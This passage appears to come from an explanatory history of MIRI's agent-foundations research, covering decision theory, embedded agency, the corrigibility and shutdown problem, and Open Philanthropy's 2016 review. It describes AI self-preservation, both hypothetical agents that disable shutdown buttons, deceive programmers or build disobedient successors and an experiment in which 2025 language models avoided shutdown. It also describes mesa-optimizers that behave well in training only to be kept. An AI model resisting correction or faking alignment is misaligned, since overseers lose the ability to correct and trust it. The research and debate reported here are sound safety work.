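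Their reply is convincing about which kind of agent it is better to be, but less so about what to do once the agent has the letter. A critic can accept every figure for average losses and still deny that they matter at that point. This disagreement was probably less important for MIRI than it is for philosophers, because someone who designs an AI chooses its decision procedure in advance and would usually want the one that does best on average.

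### Programs that read each other's code

The clearest positive result in this area is about the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, while mutual defection gives each only 1. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code.

A program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against every other program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it would then defect against a copy with one extra comment in the code. The program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. If the opponent does the same, neither program ever finishes.

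In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true things, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem, though this is less obvious because each needs a proof about the other and mutual defection seems just as consistent. To see why they cooperate, let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates".

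1. By the FairBots' own rules, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from approving its equal, allows two agents to cooperate in this case, even if they don't use the same programming language or exactly the same axioms. Vladimir Slepnev found this result first, in an unpublished draft.

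FairBot's drawback is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger theory, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it either. The researchers did not find a satisfactory definition of the best possible program of this type.

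The 2016 paper extended the result to programs with limited resources, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still derives FairBot's cooperation with itself in much the same way. But FairBot follows a fixed rule, so unlike an agent that compares its options, it never has to consider what would happen if it chose differently.

### The five-and-ten problem

An FDT agent has to consider what would happen if its decision function gave an output other than the one it actually gives. A function has only one output for a given input, so the alternatives are as impossible as 6288 + 1048 being 3159. MIRI's researchers use the term "logical counterfactuals" for claims about what would follow from such impossibilities, and there is no accepted formal account of them.

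Yudkowsky and Soares avoided the difficulty by giving the agent in each example a graph that shows what depends on its decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had shown how to infer a graph of ordinary causes from observation and experiment. Nobody had developed a similar method for logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Their agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because they drew a link in the graph between its decision function and the prediction. The example shows what FDT recommends when the agent is given the right graph, but not how an agent could find that graph.

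An agent might instead try to prove what would follow from each action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the five-and-ten problem, which Fallenstein had written about in 2013, to show how this can go wrong. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and the code of its very simple world. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

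Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
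4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, and by Löb's theorem they therefore prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and the proof works only because the agent leaves the $10. The proof contains no mistake, so thinking for longer does not help the agent.

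Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. An agent that looked for the shortest proof about both actions would take the $10 in this simple world. But spurious proofs can be short too, and in a less predictable world the agent may find one first.

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't help much. Suppose it almost always takes the path on the left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will then expect to be broken if it goes right, and may keep left for that reason alone. Programmers could also force the agent to try each action at random now and then. This gives it real evidence, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. It might get away with a single random theft because the interviewer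 could not have foreseen it, but the interviewer would not hire an agent that was generally willing to steal.

Demski and Garrabrant did not expect future AI systems to turn down $10 bills. Humans have no trouble taking the $10, yet nobody can say exactly what they are doing right. Demski and Garrabrant took this as a sign that researchers were using the wrong basic concepts, and doubted that building more capable systems would be enough to correct them.

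### Four groups of problems

Demski and Garrabrant treat the five-and-ten problem as part of a larger puzzle about embedded agency. They compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei acts only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter tried to state precisely how AIXI fails as an embedded agent and to prove that it does.

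There was no comparable theory for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant divided what was missing into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, though they saw these as parts of a single problem.

In decision theory, researchers at first had no good account of how an agent should treat copies of itself or actions that it can prove it won't take. They made progress on copies and predictors with functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. For example, suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob will know that any hidden card is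 high, so she loses $1 on each high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob will say 50 percent and she will lose only 25 cents a game. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card. But the theory works only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do. Logical counterfactuals also remained unsolved.

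An agent's size also limits how well it can model the world. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts belief towards the ones that fit the evidence. Many of its guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is true, but no embedded agent can store a complete and accurate description of a world that contains it. Without a true hypothesis, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Reflective oracles dealt with one version of this problem, for agents with unlimited computing power that model each other. Logical induction was a first theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Researchers had made much less progress on combining rough and detailed models of the same thing. They also did not know what an agent should do if it values something that has no place in its improved model of the world.

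Robust delegation is about how an agent can create a more capable successor, or become more capable itself, without losing its original goals. It includes corrigibility and the tiling problem, for which there were still results only for limited kinds of decision procedure. Researchers had gained a better understanding of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. David Manheim and Garrabrant identified four ways in which this happens:

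- The measure is only a rough guide. A coach who picks basketball players by height will find that they are worse than their height suggested.
- Strong optimisation leads to extreme cases in which the measure no longer tracks the goal.
- The measure does not cause what people want. Umbrellas go with rain, but carrying one won't make it rain.
- Other agents deliberately manipulate the measure.

Taylor's quantiliser is a partial remedy. It takes a distribution of actions that people already trust, keeps the top fraction f by estimated value, and chooses one of those at random instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. If the average error across the trusted distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate for the chosen action is at most c/f, or 100 times c when f is 1 percent. Someone still has to supply the trusted distribution and a value for c. A quantiliser also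 has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilisers.

Subsystem alignment is about conflict between an agent and its own parts. It includes Soares's worry that training might produce a system with aims of its own. Hubinger, Garrabrant and others described this danger in detail in 2019. They called a program a mesa-optimizer if it was produced by a search and itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Such a program might behave well throughout training just so that its developers keep it.

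Demski and Garrabrant use a simple example to show why testing might not reveal the problem. A safe program prints only 1s, printing a 0 is a catastrophe, and the testers cannot understand the code. Some programs print 1s for a long time before printing a 0, and the longest such wait among programs of length L grows faster than any computable function of L. In the worst case, then, no practical amount of testing is enough. This is an argument against relying on tests alone, and developers who could read the code might do much better. Researchers could now describe the danger in this group of problems more clearly, but they had not found much of a solution.

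### Three new frameworks

MIRI's researchers also looked for better mathematical language for these problems, and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames were one attempt. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives a possible world for each combination. The payoff table for Newcomb's problem has this form, with the agent's options as rows and the states of box B as columns. Researchers can draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places, and the theory includes a way to map one frame onto another. Garrabrant used the theory to define subagents and order in time. But a frame only describes a choice, so CDT and EDT can use the same table for Newcomb's problem and recommend different actions.

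*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant 2021) introduced a new way to infer which variables come before others. Pearl's method uses graphs with arrows between variables. Garrabrant instead represents a set of possibilities as a product of independent factors, as the four outcomes of two coin tosses are the product of the first toss and the second. Roughly, one variable comes before another if the factors that determine it are among those that determine the other. Garrabrant also proved that two variables are "orthogonal" given a third, a relation he defines using only the factors, exactly when they are conditionally independent given the third in every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. Yudkowsky and Soares had doubted whether Pearl's framework could handle logical dependence, so this alternative was potentially useful for decision theory, but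 it did not provide the missing account of logical counterfactuals.

Infra-Bayesianism was aimed more directly at the problem of agents too small to describe their world. A hypothesis can leave some features of the world unspecified, and the agent judges each action by the worst expected result that the hypothesis allows. Kosoy hoped this would let researchers apply learning theory to many problems that had seemed incompatible with it. MIRI thought it might help with decision theory, reflection and combining logic with probability.

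Researchers have since tested this kind of agent on small problems. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), agents repeatedly chose between options with uncertain payoffs, one of which could be a trap. In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agents did at least as well as ordinary Bayesian agents. In a relatively safe world they did substantially worse, because they kept guarding against the trap.

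## 2014 to 2026: the attempt to define an agent that accepts being shut down

Better theories of belief and choice would help an agent pursue its goal, even if its makers had given it the wrong one. MIRI's researchers therefore wanted agents that people could correct, which they counted as part of robust delegation. From 2014 they concentrated on the simplest kind of correction, turning the agent off.

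A simple program stops when someone presses its shutdown button, but a more capable agent may know about the button and be able to interfere with it. Suppose a warehouse robot's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. It will deliver none after someone turns it off, so it can expect to deliver more if it disables the button, deceives the people who might press it, or builds a second robot that has no button. This reasoning applies to almost any goal and doesn't require a fear of death. It also applies to changes to the goal. If the programmers decide to make the robot care about safety too, it will expect the change to reduce its deliveries, so it has a reason to resist even if it knows that they always meant it to care about safety.

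### What a corrigible agent would have to do

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky, and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford, says that a corrigible agent must meet at least four conditions. The agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other agents. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to give up on a project.

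Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious solutions. One is to make the agent unsure of its goal, so that it learns from people what they want. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. The other solution is to penalise deception. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers would then look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" does not cover, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to look for them.

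To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they considered an agent that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. They asked for a utility function, meaning a rule that scores outcomes, that would satisfy five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds successors and subagents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
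5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

### Making shutdown equally attractive

Their main attempt used an idea from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. To escape this threat, a very intelligent AI would only have to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

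The warehouse robot shows why indifference takes some care. Suppose it scores one point per parcel and expects to deliver 100 if it stays on. There is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button. The robot could hide its mistakes, which would cost it 5 parcels and reduce the chance of a press to 10 percent. It could also cause trouble, which would cost it 5 parcels and raise the chance to 90 percent. Its expected score depends on how many points it gets for shutting down when someone presses the button:

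| | Shutdown worth 20 | Shutdown worth 100 | Shutdown worth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 60 | 100 | 300 |
| Hide mistakes | 87.5 | 95.5 | 135.5 |
| Cause trouble | 27.5 | 99.5 | 459.5 |

The robot hides its mistakes if shutdown is worth too little, and causes trouble if it is worth too much. At 100 points it has no reason to do either. But a fixed number works only while the robot's prospects stay the same. If a huge order comes in and the robot expects to deliver 1,000 parcels, 100 points is far too little.

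Soares and colleagues therefore let the reward vary. Let N be the agent's score on its normal goal and S its score on a second goal that rewards a proper shutdown. The agent gets N if nobody presses the button, and S + f if somebody does. The correction term f depends on the agent's earlier action a:

> f(a) = (expected N if nobody presses, given a) − (expected S if somebody presses, given a)

Suppose S is 20 for a proper shutdown and 0 for carrying on. If the robot leaves the button alone, f is 100 − 20 = 80, so it expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button. If it hides its mistakes, it expects 95 either way, so it leaves the button alone. Once someone has pressed the button, f can no longer change. The robot then gets 20 + 80 = 100 for shutting down and 0 + 80 = 80 for carrying on, so it shuts down.

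Soares and colleagues proved that this works in general. The agent obeys the button and will not give up any N, however little, to change the chance of a press.

### How indifference fails

The same proof shows that the agent will not give up anything to keep the button working. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody will. If a wire to the button breaks and the robot would have to give up one parcel to repair it, the robot will not repair it.

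An agent's successors, meaning the systems it builds, are a bigger problem. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. On the normal goal, the software scores 99 if it makes the machines stop on a shutdown command, and 100 if the agent leaves that feature out. If someone presses the button, the software scores 20 on the shutdown goal if the machines stop, and −1,000 if they don't, since that would be a disaster.

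With obedient machines, the agent gets 99 if nobody presses the button and 20 + (99 − 20) = 99 if somebody does. With disobedient machines, it gets 100 if nobody presses and −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 if somebody does. It chooses the disobedient machines because the correction term cancels the entire loss from the disaster, however large that loss is.

The agent may also try to manage the news. Suppose its normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent expects 5 if it only watches the coin, but it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of the normal goal given no press is 10, and the correction term makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. An agent that can't reach its own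 button might commit to doing something destructive whenever things go badly, so that people will press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might help fix this last problem. It arises because the agent judges the arm by what an unpressed button would reveal about the coin, much as evidential decision theory judges an action by what it reveals about the world. The researchers were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because the compensation that causes it is also central to making the agent indifferent. Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem, but his agents act as though they had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

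### What the 2015 paper concluded

None of the proposals met all five requirements, and Soares and colleagues called the problem "wide-open". They suspected that no simple combination of the normal goal and the shutdown goal would work. They were also unsure how much an agent should give up to keep its successors obedient. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as before will give up nothing for this, while one that puts obedience above everything else might waste enormous resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down. Even the shutdown goal is hard to specify, because an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its cranes at once.

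The researchers never meant to fit the shutdown button to a real machine. They expected the eventual theory of corrigibility to look nothing like their two utility functions, and thought it might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether. The failure was therefore limited to one framework, which they had chosen because it was simple.

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have since made the stronger claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural", because a good plan for almost any goal includes staying on and keeping the goal. The better an agent is at planning, the more strongly its own reasoning favours resisting correction. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility*, a post on LessWrong, emphasises that the 2015 results follow directly from expected-utility maximisation and need no unusual assumptions about agents. The results are therefore hard to dispute for agents that maximise expected utility,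 but they leave open whether an agent could be useful without doing so.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems showing that similar trouble arises under much weaker assumptions, which do not require agents to maximise expected utility.

The first theorem is about an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The theorem's main conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what will happen after a press.

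An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but the second theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are complete. When such an agent has no preference between two options, it is exactly indifferent, so the slightest improvement to one makes it prefer that one. For example, if an agent that discovers facts is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it will prefer a long life with three to that short life. If each life can contain from zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

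According to the third theorem, an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control its shutdown button later, and the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

These theorems prove that a useful agent that accepts shutdown must break at least one of the conditions, but they leave open whether anyone can build one. Thornley went through the conditions and found none that an agent could break while clearly remaining both useful and safe. Training an agent to dislike tampering is the natural choice, but he doubted that anyone could be confident the agent had learned such a complicated concept.

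### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley then tried giving up completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposed training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, an idea he had earlier called the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. Such an agent prefers a long life with three facts to a long life with two, but has no preference between any long life and any short one, however much either one improves. By "no preference" he means that the agent chooses at random.

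That sounds as though the agent would resist shutdown at random too, but a real agent can rarely be certain how long it will last. In Thornley's example, an agent that only wants paperclips can choose between two gambles:

| | If it lasts one step | If it lasts two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90 percent) | 3 paperclips (10 percent) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10 percent) | 2 paperclips (90 percent) | 1.8 |

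An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown gives it only 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the gambles separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it allows shutdown. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect how long it would live. It accepts shutdown even if its goal is completely wrong.

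The result holds only if resisting shutdown always requires the agent to give something up. Critics, including Yudkowsky, have argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and so has a reason to complete them. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. A larger limitation is that he considers only shutdown. The 2015 paper also required agents to repair their safety measures and pass corrigibility on to successors, and utility indifference failed most badly on the last of these.

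Unlike most of MIRI's theory, this proposal led quickly to experiments. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that reduces the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing the length at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to deep reinforcement learning and to two language models, Qwen and Llama. It also tested the language models on unfamiliar tasks where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The average probability that they did so fell from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. These results are encouraging for an early test, although the probability would be zero for an agent that fully satisfied the theory.

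### Does the problem arise, and is the cure worth it?

David Thorstad, another philosopher, thinks Thornley's training makes agents much less useful. His *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an agent that has two steps to collect coins on a small grid, but gains three more if it moves onto a button. An ordinary agent learns to take the extra steps and collect both coins. An agent with Thornley's training chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues found that their agents were 11 or 18 percent more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the learning algorithm. But they compared each agent only with the best possible result for the length of game it played, so, as they acknowledge, their measure leaves out the coins an agent misses by choosing the short game.

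Thorstad also doubts that the theorems describe the situation people fear. In Thornley's set-up, nobody asks the agent to shut down. A request would be evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent with some concern for people might stop for that reason. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already used the idea that a request is evidence in designing agents that learn their goals from people.

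MIRI would presumably reply with the example of the drugged humans. An agent that has learned the wrong lesson about what people want can treat a request to stop as evidence of their wishes and still carry on. Thorstad accepts that an agent indifferent to human wishes would resist shutdown, but says that anyone who expects such an agent has to argue for it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what training produces, which Thornley's theorems cannot settle.

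Other theorems are meant to connect training with shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that most goals consistent with an agent's training could lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation, but they assumed that training does not favour any of these goals over the others. Thorstad objects that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what most rearrangements of its values would lead to.

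Thorstad also reviews some direct evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The behaviour may have come more from confusion about the instructions than from a drive to stay on, and nothing important depended on the outcome, so the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

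### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *0. CAST*, the first post in a 2024 series, MIRI researcher Max Harms instead proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target". The AI would treat itself as a flawed tool and try to give its "principal", the person in charge, the power to fix it. Any second goal would give it a reason to resist correction. Without one, it could still do useful work because its principal wanted it to. Harms thought corrigibility was much simpler than human values. He also hoped that developers who fell slightly short of it could recover, because an imperfectly corrigible AI might help them notice its flaws.

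He also proposed a formula for the principal's power, which the AI would maximise. Roughly, this power is how much better things turn out, by a given set of values, when the principal acts on those values than when the principal acts on others.

In 2025 Harms reported that an AI maximising this formula might ruin the universe. The AI could serve the principal whenever the principal's actions did not match the principal's real values, and make things as terrible as possible whenever they did. Actions and values differ only in the hypothetical cases in the first part of the formula, so that part stays high. They always match in the second part, so it becomes hugely negative, and subtracting it raises the AI's score. If good service is worth 10 and ruin −100, the AI scores 10 − (−100) = 110. Real people's actions usually match their values, so in practice the AI would choose ruin.

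Without the subtraction, this incentive disappears, but an AI with unclear instructions might then accumulate power while it waited for clearer ones. Harms recommended discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale. He had found the mistake by accident while working on a toy problem. None of the researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed it, and as far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had seriously checked the mathematics.

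Harms also became less hopeful that developers could fix an AI that was almost corrigible. A small change to a neural network can have a large effect on its corrigibility, and the nearest fully corrigible mind might need an entirely different design. Without a good theory of minds, developers might also remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, helped persuade him of both points. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen doubts that attempting CAST would make an early superintelligent AI behave any better, while Harms still considers it the most plausible approach.

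Nobody has really tested which of them is right. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Harms proposed applying the idea to foundation models, the large models behind current AI systems. But Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that October that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks and no training runs.

### Proofs for agents built to order

Aran Nayebi claimed a positive result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He separated safety goals, such as deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch, from the reward for doing the task, and gave them so much more weight that no amount of task reward could outweigh them. He proved that the safety goals still dominate when the agent has learned them with some error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*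 (2025) argues for a similar ranking, using "non-Archimedean" utilities, which allow one good to outweigh any quantity of another.

This is the closest anyone has come to a solution so far, but it applies to agents whose builders have already specified the right safety goals and trained them into the agents accurately enough. Soares and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this for deception. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will remain safe after being hacked, though checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

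Most of the other proposals since 2015 have made progress by giving up part of the original problem. Thornley leaves out the requirements about repairs and successors, and Harms gives up any goal besides corrigibility. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) drops the requirement that an agent should not try to cause its own shutdown. It proposes agents that seek shutdown, so that an AI that escaped human control would turn itself off. It also treats the risk that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the button as less serious than the 2015 paper did.

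So there is good evidence that the five requirements are hard to satisfy together, at least for an agent that maximises expected utility. There is much weaker evidence that people have tried hard to achieve corrigibility itself and failed. Few people have worked on it, a serious error in Harms's formula went unnoticed for about a year, and experiments on Thornley's proposal began only in 2024.

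## 2016 to 2018: how the theory was graded before the verdict

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It recruited a dozen people from outside MIRI to judge the theory. It was hard to find outsiders who understood both the mathematics and its purpose, because MIRI belonged to no university and often worked on problems that fitted no academic field.

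### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant Agent Foundations was to reducing the risks of advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI leaned towards results by newer staff, to show what an extra researcher might contribute. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about systems that reason about themselves. None was mainly about decision theory or corrigibility.

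Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

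A paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on HOL, a logic that some proof-checking software uses, impressed the reviewers most. Their program implements trust in successors for any fixed number of generations, assuming that certain enormous infinite sets exist. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser considered the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it as less promising for safety than most research, because real AI systems would probably not work mainly by proving theorems.

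Another paper, *Inductive Coherence*, gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and was rated lower. One professor pointed out that the algorithm was extremely slow, and an adviser pointed out that its guarantees covered only what happens eventually. The method even allowed a system to be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing power. The slowness and the limited guarantees were the main objections, and both also apply to logical induction.

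Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks compared with other research it might fund. It described the second conclusion as particularly tentative. Its staff compared the total output they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if someone used deep learning to develop transformative AI within 20 years.

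Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It chose to give something because its own assessment might be wrong, few others worked on the problem, and MIRI had been early to explain why alignment mattered. In the comments on Richard Ngo's retrospective *What just happened* (2026), Wei Dai claims that a larger grant would have supported a plan for a small team to build a self-improving AI. Ngo asks for evidence that MIRI still had such a plan in 2016, and replies that the plan would have failed gracefully anyway, because its first step was to solve agent foundations.

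### What MIRI said about its grades

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the review could not show whether the research had succeeded. But by the same reasoning, almost no unfavourable outside opinion could count against the research.

Yudkowsky had explained part of the reason in an email before the reviews. He thought progress in AI safety mostly meant clearer concepts, and that the ideas that eventually mattered would look obvious in hindsight. He thought a proof that looked difficult more likely meant that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, reviewers who looked for technical difficulty would reward the wrong papers. This is a fair warning about the comparison with a graduate student, but it does not answer the whole review. The adviser who criticised *Inductive Coherence* had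 also looked for conceptual insight and was not optimistic about finding any, while admitting to not understanding the result deeply.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor another of the papers, on learning from patterns in the results of computations, was very compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest methods for respecting logic and for learning patterns did not fit together. The attempt to combine them led to logical induction, which most of the reviewers had not seen when they graded the two papers.

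Soares also agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that by default nobody would have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He suspected that he differed from the advisers mainly in thinking that such systems would be much harder to align without that understanding, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. The second belief mattered because a theory of some other kind of system would be far less useful if nobody could change the direction of AI research.

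### Two accounts of why the work mattered

Soares admitted that he found it hard to convey the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems. Early in 2017, Jessica Taylor wrote up the main motivations for what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design" (MIRI, *February 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). The term covers the parts of Agent Foundations about how an agent should reason and decide, but not corrigibility or value learning.

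Taylor distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning that emerges inside it. In the Go program AlphaGo, the designers understand the search through possible moves and the training method, but not how the trained network suggests moves. She argued that the first AI able to carry out a pivotal act would have to be good at choosing actions by their consequences. If AI developed as usual, this ability would appear in the parts nobody understood, probably along with a goal nobody had chosen. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning that designers could build in deliberately.

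Taylor conceded that the choice of topics such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for. She also said that theory usually lags behind practice. Soares replied that developers did not need to understand good reasoning to build a powerful AI, and that he would have been less worried if they did.

Dewey gave a simpler version of the case a few months later. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, reconstructed it like this:

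1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers should therefore start by developing such an account.

Soares called this a decent summary but wanted to change the third step. He did not expect an AGI's code to be free of bugs. He worried that early design choices that looked small could later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the way the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security problems decades later. He thought a careful team that failed would most likely either be unable to build AGI at all, or see that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable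 time.

### Dewey's 10 percent

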